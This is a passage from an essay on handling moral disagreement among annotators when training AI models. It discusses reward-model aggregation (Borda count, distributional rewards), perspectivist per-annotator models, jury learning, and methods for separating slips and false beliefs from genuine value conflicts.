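The labels on the parent item do not record how strongly annotators feel, and comparisons have the same weakness. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison from each annotator cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two replies from one evenly divided between strong opposing preferences. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons from each annotator can distinguish them.

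Even with a common scale, averaging involves the moral choice to disregard how evenly benefits are spread. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply worth 2 to everybody with a reply worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2. Multiplying people's benefits instead of adding them would rank the first reply higher, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

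Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied the effect of "hidden context" on reward models. Hidden context is anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity when a developer pools everyone's comparisons anonymously. They proved that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the Bradley–Terry scores rank replies by Borda count, which is the share of annotators who prefer a reply to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives. The scores are therefore not a simple average of how much people value each reply.

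Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the loss is at its lowest, its derivative with respect to each score is zero. This requires each reply's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, to equal its actual average win rate, which is its Borda count. Raising a reply's score always raises its predicted win rate, so a reply with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

Suppose the chatbot has three possible replies about the parent. Reply A says that reading the messages was wrong, B recommends talking to the child first, and C says that parents may read whatever they like. Six annotators rank them A, B, C, and the other four rank them B, C, A.

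| Reply | Annotators who prefer it to A | To B | To C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 6 | 0.6 |
| B | 4 | – | 10 | 0.7 |
| C | 4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

Reply B gets the highest score, although six of the ten annotators prefer A to both alternatives. If A and B were the only replies, A would score 0.41 higher than B. With C included, B scores about 0.3 higher than A. Adding paraphrases of C would increase B's lead, since all ten annotators would prefer B to each of them. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-duplicates a particular problem for language models, which can easily produce many versions of the same answer.

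A defender of averaging might be happy with B, which nobody ranks last. Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable replies over polarising ones, though critics complain that it favours bland ones. The strength of this defence depends partly on whether the annotators disagree in attitude or in belief. A reply they can all accept has an obvious appeal if they disagree in attitude, but if they disagree in belief, drawing fewer objections doesn't make a compromise more likely to be true.

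The Borda count can also underweight the interests of a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Mentioning the grant would slightly inconvenience these users but greatly help the others, so it has the higher average benefit. However, it has the lower Borda count, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

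Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply, as careless clicking might. They also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. An annotator who very strongly approved of stabbing strangers could dominate an average of strengths of feeling, but would have little effect on a Borda count.

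### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy was to predict a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single score. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each reply, and predicts that people will prefer reply a to reply b with probability

Φ((μₐ − μ_b)/√(sₐ² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. A reply that divides people should get a large s.

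They tested this on comparisons that annotators had made by two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion applied to each. Differences between the replies accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data alone, 77 per cent on the harmlessness data, and only 53 per cent on the two combined. The lower combined figure indicated that something outside the text was affecting people's choices, but it did not identify the cause. Careless annotators or two camps with opposed values might also have lowered the figure.

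Fang and colleagues showed that comparisons alone don't determine the scale of these distributions. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so no value of s is large in itself. They added labels for whether a reply exceeds a lower and a higher threshold of quality. If 84 per cent of a reply's scores exceed the lower threshold and 50 per cent exceed the higher one, the mean is at the higher threshold and the standard deviation is the distance between the two. They obtained these labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the scale depends on how those models judge quality.

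A normal distribution also has only one peak, which for the ratings of the school's plan would be at −0.6, a rating nobody gave. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, avoid this with a model that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score. Repeating the process produces many scores for the same reply, and these can form several clusters. Wang and colleagues compared the scores with repeated human ratings and found more distinct clusters where people disagreed more. To rank replies on standard tests, they still averaged the sampled scores. This suits a defender of averaging, who can model the whole distribution and take the mean only when a single number is needed.

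When annotators give graded ratings, a simpler method is to train a model on the share of annotators who chose each rating. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports that models trained this way learned which items had the most widely spread ratings, even though they weren't trained to predict the spread.

### What recent studies say averaging loses

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts in which three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on 950 of the test posts. On 405 of these (43 per cent), they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. Annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. For 58 per cent of the pairs of annotators who disagreed on these 405 posts, the highlighted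 words overlapped by more than half, so many annotators had evidently noticed the same words but judged them differently.

The researchers trained one classifier on majority labels, one on soft labels and one with a separate output for each annotator. They averaged the third classifier's outputs to get its final prediction.

| Training method | Accuracy where annotators agreed | Accuracy where they disagreed | Confidence when wrong on the hate/offensive boundary |
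|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80% | 58% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80% | 58% | 0.65 |
| Separate outputs, averaged | 83% | 55% | 0.50 |

On disputed posts, each classifier matched a minority annotator's label only about 30 per cent of the time. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training cannot fix this, and that developers should change how they collect labels.

The results weaken the case for averaging less than the case for majority voting. Accuracy is scored against one correct label per post, so a classifier that learned a two-to-one split perfectly would get no credit for the minority's share. Soft labels did make the classifier less confident in its mistakes, which is part of their purpose. Three annotators also give only a rough estimate of how a wider population would divide. If the population were split evenly between two labels, three people drawn from it would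 all agree a quarter of the time, so some of the "agreed" posts may be contested too.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that aggregation discards replies that most people accept. They recruited Malaysian participants from several ethnic groups, 20 of whom remained in the final sample, and used 107 prompts about local and often contested matters. For each prompt, three participants judged three replies and could accept as many as they liked. For 85 of the prompts (79 per cent), two or more replies were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. A method that keeps only the most accepted reply would discard the others.

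A single winner can be misleading. Participants accepted the replies in position A 212 times, B 220 times and C 193 times, but A was the single winner on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14.

The averages preserve the near-tie, with acceptance rates of 66, 69 and 60 per cent. The near-tie is lost only when someone picks a winner, so the study is better evidence against picking winners than against averaging. Ties for first place on 41 per cent of the prompts may also have distorted the count of wins. The 79 per cent figure is weak evidence that participants accepted the discarded replies deliberately. They accepted about 65 per cent of all the replies they judged, and if they had done so at random, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more majority-accepted replies. Participants' written reasons are better evidence.

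*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case against a single average. The researchers asked 100 people in the United States to rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to answer each of 150 prompts. They chose mostly borderline prompts, and ratings varied most for those of middling to high harm. For comparison, three plainly harmful prompts averaged 92 and three plainly benign ones averaged 7. They then gave the language model GPT-4.1 ratings for 100 of the prompts and had it predict each person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by an average of about 20 points when it had seen that person's own ratings, about 25 when it had seen only the group's averages, and about 26 when it had seen no ratings.

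A defender of averaging can answer that no single number could match 100 people who disagree, and that an average is meant to summarise the group. The choice of error measure also matters, because the mean minimises squared error, whereas Li and colleagues measured absolute error, which the median minimises. They also found that features of the prompts explained 27 per cent of the variation in ratings, while annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2 per cent. This suggests that the item matters more than who judges it. But the better predictions from people's own ratings indicate that they can differ in ways a questionnaire misses. Some of that improvement may be unrelated to their views about harm, because past ratings also show whether a person tends to use high or low numbers.

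## The view that the conflict should be represented as it stands

A developer can also keep all ten labels on the parent item, record who gave each one, and train a model to predict how Ruth, Tom and the others would label new items. Supporters of this approach think merging the labels destroys what the developer set out to learn. If the labels express attitudes, the merged label of 0.6 is not the attitude of any of the ten annotators. If moral claims are true only from a perspective, "wrong" may be true from Ruth's and false from Tom's, but none of the ten has a perspective from which it is 0.6 true.

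A majority vote on a single item at least produces a verdict that most annotators gave, but over many items, majority verdicts can add up to a set of opinions that nobody holds. Suppose ten annotators judge ten actions. Each action splits them six to four, with the majority choosing "wrong", and the dissenters rotate so that everyone dissents on four. The majority condemns all ten actions, but every annotator thinks that four of them are not wrong. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, call the single voice of a model trained on merged labels an "aggregated pseudo-human".

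Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, also object that a majority verdict may match no individual's judgments. In their medical example, thirteen radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89 per cent. But if every radiologist makes mistakes, a good majority verdict should sometimes differ from each of them. The mismatch is a problem only if the labels were supposed to record the annotators' own positions, so the objection is much stronger for attitudes than for diagnoses.

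### Perspectivism and human label variation

Cabitza and colleagues distinguish weak from strong perspectivism. Weak perspectivists collect labels from many people but may still merge them into one label per item. Strong perspectivists keep the labels separate when they train and test the model. By this definition, a developer who asks ten annotators about the parent and takes a majority vote is already a weak perspectivist. Only strong perspectivism conflicts with merging labels.

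Most of the benefits that Cabitza and colleagues list concern the quality of data and models. Separate labels preserve information about borderline cases, may help models perform well and report uncertainty, and could reveal the mistakes people typically make. A moral realist can accept all of this, including the last point, which holds only if some labels are mistaken. Cabitza and colleagues also want to avoid presenting a majority group's opinion as objective advice. A realist can accept this argument about fairness too, since the minority may be right.

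Their claim that some phenomena cannot be reduced to a single category comes closest to metaethics, but they illustrate it with ambiguous language and inconsistent clinical signs, not moral questions. They cite a study in which doctors disagreed in over half of cases about whether patients had Parkinson's disease, and group discussion did not resolve all the disagreement. A realist would point out that there is still a right answer about whether a patient has Parkinson's.

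Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, as opposed to errors such as lapses of attention. Plank's argument is largely practical: testing models against a single label hides how well they work, and richer labels might reduce how much data developers need. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because disagreement implies that the views involved cannot all hold. This is a good reason to avoid the word when one annotator labels a picture "painting" and another "bird", since both are right, but it is a weaker reason in moral cases. If Ruth wants no parent to read a teenager's messages in secret and Tom wants worried parents to do it, their attitudes conflict even if neither label is false.

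Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, distinguish some of the cases that the term "variation" groups together. They call an input ambiguous if it lacks information that people need to interpret it, and polyphonic if it is open to several valid perspectives. "I hate boomers" is clear, but people dispute whether boomers can be targets of hate speech. The parent item is probably both ambiguous and polyphonic, because it leaves out whether the child is in danger, and people who agree about the danger may still give different verdicts.

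The difficulty is deciding what counts as a "valid" perspective. Khurana and colleagues treat an input as having only one perspective when people are unanimous. Taken literally, this means a single annotator who approved of stabbing strangers would make the wrongness of stabbing a polyphonic question.

### A separate output for each annotator

Most annotators label too few items for a developer to train a whole model on each person. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, let annotators share most of one model:

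1. A language model, called the encoder, converts a text into a list of 768 numbers that represents its content.
2. Each annotator has an output layer of their own, which converts those numbers into the probability that this person would choose each label.
3. During training, the developer compares each output with the label that the annotator actually gave, and skips annotators who did not label the text.
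4. The resulting corrections adjust both the annotator's own layer and the shared encoder, so everyone's labels help to improve the encoder.

The researchers tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts as hateful or not, with about three per post. The researchers compared the majority vote of the 18 outputs with the annotators' majority label. They measured performance by F1, which reaches 100 if a model flags every hateful post and no others. The F1 was 59.5, against 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels and 53.5 for 18 entirely separate models. The spread of the outputs also tracked the annotators' disagreement better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did.

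Majority labels may be harder to learn from because they can be inconsistent even when every annotator is consistent. If different people label two posts that contain the same phrase, the majority may find the phrase hateful in one post but not in the other. The merged labels don't record who labeled each post, so a model trained on them cannot attribute the difference to the change in annotators. This data quality problem would exist even if there were a right answer about each post.

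### When a few labels look like a conviction

The method worked less well on an emotion dataset labeled by 82 annotators, where it beat the model trained on majority labels for only two of six emotions. Twenty-nine of the annotators had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training data, and some had never marked certain emotions. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues removed those 29, the method did better on four of the six, though by small margins.

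When an annotator has labelled only a few items, chance variation can look like a firm moral view. Suppose that everyone in a pool has a 60 per cent chance of calling any given item wrong. An annotator who labels ten items has about a one in six chance of calling eight or more wrong, and a model that fitted those labels closely would classify this person as unusually strict. For an annotator who labels 100 items, the chance of calling 80 or more wrong is below one in ten thousand.

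Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, reduce this risk by giving the model less freedom. They represent each annotator by an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns, and add it to the representation of the text:

g(x, a) = e(x) + f(a)

where e(x) represents text x and f(a) represents annotator a. One classifier, shared by everyone, converts g(x, a) into a label. Training penalises large embeddings, so an annotator with few labels tends to keep an embedding near zero, and the model then predicts their label mostly from the text. In one version, training also moves two annotators' embeddings closer together when they give a text the same label, and further apart when they give it different ones.

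On three datasets about offensive language and irony, that version predicted individual labels better than separate outputs, by 2 to 8 F1 points. The separate outputs did worse than a model trained only on majority labels, even though they were designed to capture individuals. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) also reports good results for annotator embeddings on emotion and humour, and suggests that people's feelings differ more on these subjects.

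The penalty pulls a sincere annotator with unusual views and ten labels towards the average as strongly as it pulls someone who clicked at random. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead describes grouping annotators who tend to agree and training a model for each group. This outperformed both majority voting and training a separate model for each annotator. But it still merges labels within each group, so it should work best where annotators form a few camps. Even with more data per person or group, we cannot tell a conviction from a consistent misreading of the question, because both produce a stable pattern of labels.

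General-purpose language models are another way to predict an individual's labels from little data. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave a model examples of a person's earlier labels, and it effectively predicted that person's label on a new text. They were taking part in a competition organised by Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*), which scored predictions of individual labels separately from predictions of soft labels. A model could correctly predict that six of ten annotators will condemn the parent and still be wrong about which six. However, the datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference, so the competition did not test moral labels.

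### Different thresholds and different rankings

Ruth may simply be stricter than Tom, or the two may rank actions in different orders. A simple model makes the difference clear. Suppose that each item i has a severity sᵢ, which is the same for everyone, and each annotator j has a threshold tⱼ for calling an action wrong. Then

P(annotator j labels item i "wrong") = σ(sᵢ − tⱼ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), as before. The probability is 50 per cent when the severity equals the threshold, and it rises as the severity increases. The table gives the results if Ruth's threshold is 0 and Tom's is 2.

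| Action | Severity | Chance that Ruth says "wrong" | Chance that Tom says "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent asks to see the messages | −2 | 12% | 2% |
| A parent secretly reads the messages | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| A parent sells the messages to a newspaper | 4 | 98% | 88% |

Ruth and Tom will often label the middle item differently, but they rank the three actions in the same order. Everyone in this model must rank them that way, because higher severity raises everyone's probability.

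Now consider another parent, who sees signs that a child is in danger and decides not to look at the messages. Suppose Ruth thinks that secretly reading messages is worse than this, and Tom thinks it is less bad. No single set of severities can fit both of them. The model needs a severity that depends on the annotator, for example

P(annotator j labels item i "wrong") = σ(wⱼ · xᵢ − tⱼ)

Here xᵢ lists features of the item, such as the invasion of privacy and the risk to the child, and wⱼ lists how much annotator j cares about each. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Suppose secret reading scores 2 for privacy and 0 for risk, and failing to look scores 0 for privacy and 2 for risk. If Ruth's weights are 1 for privacy and 0.5 for risk, her severities are 2 for secret reading and 1 for failing to look. If Tom's weights are 0.5 and 1, his severities are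 1 and 2.

When annotators differ only in their thresholds, a developer can put all the items on one scale and need only choose a cutoff, but no common scale fits annotators who rank items in opposite orders. Opposite rankings are also better evidence of a difference in values. A difference in threshold might mean only that Ruth calls any regrettable act "wrong" and Tom keeps the word for acts that deserve blame. Opposite rankings are harder to explain that way, though different beliefs about how much danger the child is in could still produce them.

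Some annotator-specific models can represent only thresholds. If the shared classifier in the embedding method is a single linear layer with weights v, then

v · (e(x) + f(a)) = v · e(x) + v · f(a)

The last term is the same for every text, so the embedding raises or lowers all of an annotator's scores by the same amount, which has the same effect as changing the annotator's threshold. A separate output layer for each annotator can weigh the features of a text differently, so the model can rank two texts in opposite orders for different annotators.

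### Predicting individual labels on moral tweets

In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren and colleagues compared models of both kinds on the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, in which annotators marked the moral concerns that tweets expressed. The 23 annotators had each labelled about a seventh of the tweets on average, but a few had labelled far more, and some groups of annotators had no tweets in common. For each of five pairs of virtue and vice, such as care and harm, the models predicted whether a particular annotator would mark the virtue, the vice or neither. Between 80 and 91 per cent of labels were "neither".

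The baseline was BERT, a widely used language model, which the researchers trained on the tweets without any information about the annotators, so it made the same prediction for everyone. The bias-only model added three numbers for each annotator, one per answer, to the scores BERT produced from the text. This is a version of the threshold model for three answers, and it needs only 69 extra numbers for all 23 people. The linear model condensed each text to 256 numbers and gave each annotator their own weights for them, so it could also rank tweets differently for different people. The researchers tested the models only on tweets they had kept out of training.

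| Moral concern | Baseline F1 | Gain from the bias-only model | Gain from the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | +6.4 | +16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | +7.3 | +14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | +2.2 | +7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | +2.8 | +7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | +1.4 | +5.2 |
| Average | 62.6 | +4.2 | +10.2 |

The linear model gained about ten points over the baseline, and the bias-only model gained about four. Constant differences in how readily people use each label therefore explain some of the improvement, but probably not most of it. The gains were largest for authority and purity, two of the concerns annotators agreed on least.

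The bias-only model is easier to interpret. Two annotators who had seen similar tweets both leaned towards marking harm and away from marking care. On fairness, one leaned towards "neither" and the other away from it. A single strictness score for each person would not have captured this pattern.

Other results were less favourable. When Ren and colleagues replaced the learned biases with a simple tally of how often each annotator used each label, the predictions were about as good. They also averaged the linear model's predictions for all 23 annotators to recover one merged label per tweet, but this did substantially worse than a baseline trained on merged labels. Many of the predictions were for people who had never labelled anything on that tweet's topic. The researchers had no information about the annotators' politics or backgrounds, so they could not check whether the learned patterns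 matched anyone's moral outlook.

Ren and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a learnable feature of subjective tasks rather than noise. Their results show that individual labels are partly predictable, but an annotator who had misunderstood the definition of purity would also differ predictably from the others. Because groups of annotators worked on different topics, an annotator's identity also gives the model information about a tweet's topic, which may account for some of the gain.

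In *Moral Disagreement over Serious Matters*, an earlier study of the same corpus, Álvarez and Araque (2024) used a more laborious method. They trained a separate copy of BERT on each annotator's labels, combined each tweet with all the copies' predictions in one sentence, and trained a final model to predict the majority label from that sentence. F1 rose from 64.7 to 88.7 on the All Lives Matter tweets and also rose on the other five topics. Training separate models had a clear weakness, however, since the copy for an annotator with only 94 labels scored 13.5, while another annotator's copy scored 79.4 on the same topic.

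Álvarez and Araque call it odd to score a perspectivist method against majority labels. The gains may also be inflated, because if the copies were trained on the test tweets, their predictions would largely repeat the labels that made up the majority. Ren and colleagues' comparison is more informative because they scored each prediction of a person's label against the label that person gave.

### Choosing a jury

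A developer who can predict every annotator's label still has to decide whose labels to use. Gordon and colleagues designed jury learning to make that decision explicit. To build a filter for toxic comments, for example, a developer would do the following:

1. Train a model to predict any annotator's rating of a comment from the text, the annotator's identity and the groups they belong to.
2. Specify a jury, such as twelve people of whom six are women and six are men.
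3. Fill the seats at random with annotators who fit the description, predict each juror's rating and take the average.
4. Repeat this with many juries of the same composition and use the median result.

The developer can also see how often juries with that composition disagree and search for the smallest change in composition that would reverse the verdict. For the parent item, a jury made up mostly of parents of teenagers might well acquit, while a jury of people who were recently teenagers might convict.

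Critics may object that a developer who selects people by group is stereotyping them. Gordon and colleagues tested how well a person's groups predict their ratings. Their dataset had 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of over 17,000. A standard model trained on merged ratings missed individuals' ratings by 0.90 points on average. A model that also used annotators' groups, such as race, gender and political affiliation, missed by 0.81. Adding each annotator's individual identity reduced the error to 0.61, so groups accounted for less than a third of the total improvement.

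Fleisig and colleagues likewise report that gender, age, education and sexual orientation did not predict disagreement well in one study of hate speech. In another, social media use and opinions on whether toxic content is a problem predicted it much better. Merging labels still leaves differences in error between groups, though. The standard model's error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for the jury model.

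Jury learning predicts each annotator's labels individually and uses groups only to decide who may fill a jury seat. This answers the objection about prediction, but a developer who reserves six seats for women still assumes that gender is a relevant difference. For moral labels, it might be better to choose jurors by how they labelled earlier items.

The choice of jurors had a moderate effect on verdicts. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse the juries of 16. These juries had 2.9 times the original pool's share of non-White members, and they changed about 14 per cent of the verdicts. Annotators had disagreed more about the comments whose verdicts changed than about the rest.

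### Which attitudes deserve weight

An accurate record of people's attitudes includes their worst ones. Gordon and colleagues accept that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist model. The annotator who approves of stabbing strangers could also sit on a jury, and the predicted labels would give no reason to exclude this person. A prediction that someone will answer "not wrong" is a factual claim about that person, so it can be correct even if the action is wrong.

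For the same reason, a moral realist can use annotator-specific models. When a developer needs a single answer, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest applying MACE, a program that estimates how trustworthy annotators are, to the predicted labels. So attitudes and perspectives provide a motive for building these models, but the models' success is not evidence that moral labels express attitudes or are true only from a perspective.

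Fleisig and colleagues complain that perspectivists often do not say whose views count or where acceptable disagreement ends. They suggest that a developer might accept the labels "painting" and "bird" for a painting of a bird, but not "cat". Setting such a limit is harder for moral labels, because the developer has to make a moral judgement about which verdicts are tolerable.

Perspectivists can reply that a majority vote also involves choosing whose judgments count, but hides the choice. It gives the most weight to whichever groups happen to be largest in the pool, and the pool for the toxicity dataset was about 74 per cent White. Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish the composition of their juries so that people affected by the verdicts can object. The chance to object is a good reason to prefer a chosen jury to an accidental one, but publishing a choice does not justify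 it. A developer who excludes the annotator who approves of stabbing must rely on their own moral views, which even an expressivist or a relativist may do.

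## Telling the two kinds of disagreement apart in the data

A developer who averages the ten labels on the parent item needs to know whether they express beliefs or attitudes, because the average means something different in each case. Someone who keeps the labels separate would like to know which conflicts will last, but neither question can be answered from the labels alone. Stevenson thought that evidence can end a disagreement in attitude when the attitudes depend on different beliefs, so the developer could correct the annotators' slips, give them all the same facts, and see whether Ruth and Tom still disagree.

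### A procedure for the parent item

The developer could proceed as follows:

1. After some weeks, ask each annotator to label the item again, without showing them any earlier labels.
2. Ask each annotator what they think happened and why they chose their label.
3. Give everyone the same fuller description, covering the points on which their assumptions differed, and ask for the label again.
4. Let annotators who still differ exchange reasons.
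5. Collect a final label from each annotator in private.

Annotators should relabel the item before they see anyone else's reasons. If they relabel it afterwards, the developer cannot easily tell whether someone who changed their label noticed a slip or gave in to the group.

Suppose Nadia, one of the six who answered "wrong", believed the parent had posted the messages online. In fact, the parent showed them to nobody, and Nadia no longer objects when she learns this. Suppose also that Paul, one of the four who answered "not wrong", meant to click "wrong".

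| Annotators | First label | What the developer finds | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and four others | Wrong | Nothing to correct | Wrong |
| Nadia | Wrong | A false belief about the messages | Not wrong |
| Tom and two others | Not wrong | Nothing to correct | Not wrong |
| Paul | Not wrong | A slip | Wrong |

The labels split six to four both before and after the corrections, so the average stays at 0.6 and 24 of the 45 pairs of annotators disagree each time. But two of the original ten labels did not reflect what the annotators thought of the parent's actual conduct, while all ten final labels do.

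The same ten labels could have led to a different result. If all six annotators who answered "wrong" had shared Nadia's false belief, correcting it could have produced ten labels of "not wrong". If the other four had all made a slip like Paul's, correcting the slips would have produced ten labels of "wrong". Counts alone cannot distinguish these cases from a lasting conflict, so the developer has to go back to the annotators and record who changed their label and why.

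### Labels that annotators take back

A second labelling catches most slips because people seldom make the same one twice. If annotators misclick 5 per cent of the time, independently each time, Paul has a 95 per cent chance of giving his intended label the next time. But Nadia would probably answer "wrong" again, since she still thinks the messages went online. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite Krippendorff's distinction between random variation and systematic disagreement, which depends on features of the data or the annotators. Relabelling mainly exposes random variation, whereas Nadia's mistake and a conflict of values are both systematic.

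Annotators' explanations can reveal more. For *VariErr NLI*, annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and gave reasons for their labels. At least a month later, they reviewed the reasons without seeing who had written which, and stood by 89 per cent of the 1,933 they had given. Counting each label once per item, they had given 878 labels, of which 129 (15 per cent) were errors, meaning that nobody who had given the label still defended it.

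Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers kept only labels whose annotators still approved of their own reasons, and to 0.69 when they kept only labels whose reasons most of the other annotators accepted. The higher figure is less informative, because discarding labels whose reasons most others reject would raise agreement even if those labels were considered judgements. The rise to 0.50 suggests that some of the disagreement came from mistakes that annotators could recognise themselves, though by then they had also read one another's reasons. Much disagreement remained, as expected for sentences on which earlier annotators had differed.

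Vote counts did not reliably show which labels were errors. When the researchers ranked the labels by how few annotators had chosen them, 42 of the top 100 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100. In most cases, at least one annotator stood by the unpopular label. GPT-4, which was given the annotators' reasons, ranked 46 errors in its top 100. Methods that tracked how a smaller model learned the labels, without using the reasons, ranked at most 24.

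Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these data with a model of where labels come from. In their model, the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t depends on five things:

- μⱼ, the interpretation of the item that people share
- δᵢⱼ, the annotator's own stable departure from that interpretation
- βⱼ, how difficult or ambiguous the item is
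- ρᵢ, the annotator's general tendencies, such as carelessness or strictness
- σᵢⱼₜ, passing influences such as tiredness

Paul's slip is part of σ, while Nadia's false belief and whatever separates Ruth from Tom are both part of δ. Repeated labels can help to estimate δ, but they cannot show whether it comes from a factual belief, a moral belief or an attitude.

Chew and colleagues found that how often labels differed from the consensus varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between annotators (0.30). How often annotators rejected their own labels hardly varied between items (0.05) but varied a lot between annotators (1.19), though this last figure is very uncertain because there were only four annotators. The contrast still supports the idea that disagreeing with the group is different from making a mistake by one's own standards.

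They also propose a test of whether annotators are approximating one shared answer or applying their own standards. The test models the chance that one annotator, acting as judge, will accept another's label:

logit P(judge k accepts annotator i's label on item j) = α + uᵢ + vₖ + wⱼ + zᵢₖ

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, α is a baseline, and the other terms stand for the annotator, the judge, the item and the pair of people. If the item term varies most, some items are hard for everyone, which suggests a shared answer. If the annotator and pair terms vary most, certain people consistently accept each other's labels, which suggests separate standards. On moral items, however, a group that shared a false belief about teenagers would produce much the same pattern as a group that shared an attitude. A realist could also say that one of the groups applies the wrong standard.

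Developers should check some unanimous items too. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two annotators labelled 1,000 Arabic posts related to anxiety and agreed on 511. Two of the researchers then reviewed the agreed labels against the guidelines and changed 120 of them (23 per cent). They also chose labels for the 489 disputed posts but did not record their reasons, so they could not study what had caused the disagreements. They could have done so by assigning each disagreement a cause from a short list, such as "slip", "different facts" and "different reading of the guidelines".

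Sometimes a developer can spot careless work without asking anyone to label again. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined labels on political text in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" in every batch, which the paper attributes to indirect ways of expressing criticism. In later batches, confusion rose between all pairs of labels, which looks more like people labelling without paying attention. Confusion between the same two labels in every batch is unlikely to come from carelessness, but it could still come from a shared misunderstanding.

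### Giving everyone the same facts

It helps to know which annotators are unsure before supplying more facts. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had annotators mark a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single point. The average width of the ranges measures ambiguity. Disagreement is high when the ranges overlap less than randomly placed ranges of the same widths would.

Suppose annotators rate the parent from 0 (fine) to 1 (very wrong). Ruth marks a range of 0.7 to 0.9 and Tom marks 0.1 to 0.3. Their ranges are narrow and do not overlap, so ambiguity is low and disagreement is high. Two other annotators cannot decide without knowing whether the child was in danger, so both mark 0.2 to 0.8. This pair shows high ambiguity and low disagreement, because their ranges are wide and identical. The midpoints average 0.5 for both pairs, but only the second pair clearly needs another fact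 to decide.

Chen and Zhang tested two remedies on 50 word pairs that annotators rated for relatedness and 50 Wikipedia comments that they rated for toxicity. One remedy added context, such as the comment being replied to. The other had small groups discuss disputed items and write guidelines for later annotators. On the most ambiguous tenth of items, context reduced ambiguity by 21 per cent for the word pairs and 26 per cent for the comments. On the most disputed tenth, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22 per cent for the word pairs but only 11 per cent for the comments.

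A tenth of 50 items is only five, and items chosen for extreme scores tend to score less extremely when measured again, even if nothing has changed, so the true effects may be smaller. Annotators can also apply the same rule without sharing the view behind it, as with the hate speech guidelines that Röttger and colleagues tested.

When Chen and Zhang added context to every item, disagreement rose by 2 per cent for the word pairs and 3.5 per cent for the comments. More facts can increase disagreement. For example, an annotator who was undecided about the parent may turn firmly against them after learning that the child was in no danger, while another may conclude from the same fact that the parent did no harm.

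*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) takes a less direct approach. The researchers had annotators label about 50 trial samples and revised the guidelines to clear up whatever confused them. Five people then labelled each item independently. All five gave different labels on only about 1 per cent of items, from which the researchers conclude that unclear guidelines did not cause most of the remaining disagreement. That conclusion seems too strong, because a guideline with two plausible readings would divide five people between two labels and rarely produce five different ones.

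### Letting annotators exchange reasons

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 online workers for two tasks. One was to decide whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic, and the other was to decide, using a written definition, whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place. Workers first labelled the texts alone, then joined groups of three in which one member had disagreed with the other two. They discussed the text in two rounds of online chat and privately chose a final answer, which could be either label or "irresolvable". After some people dropped out, 308 groups remained for analysis, 206 split two to one and 102 split one to one.

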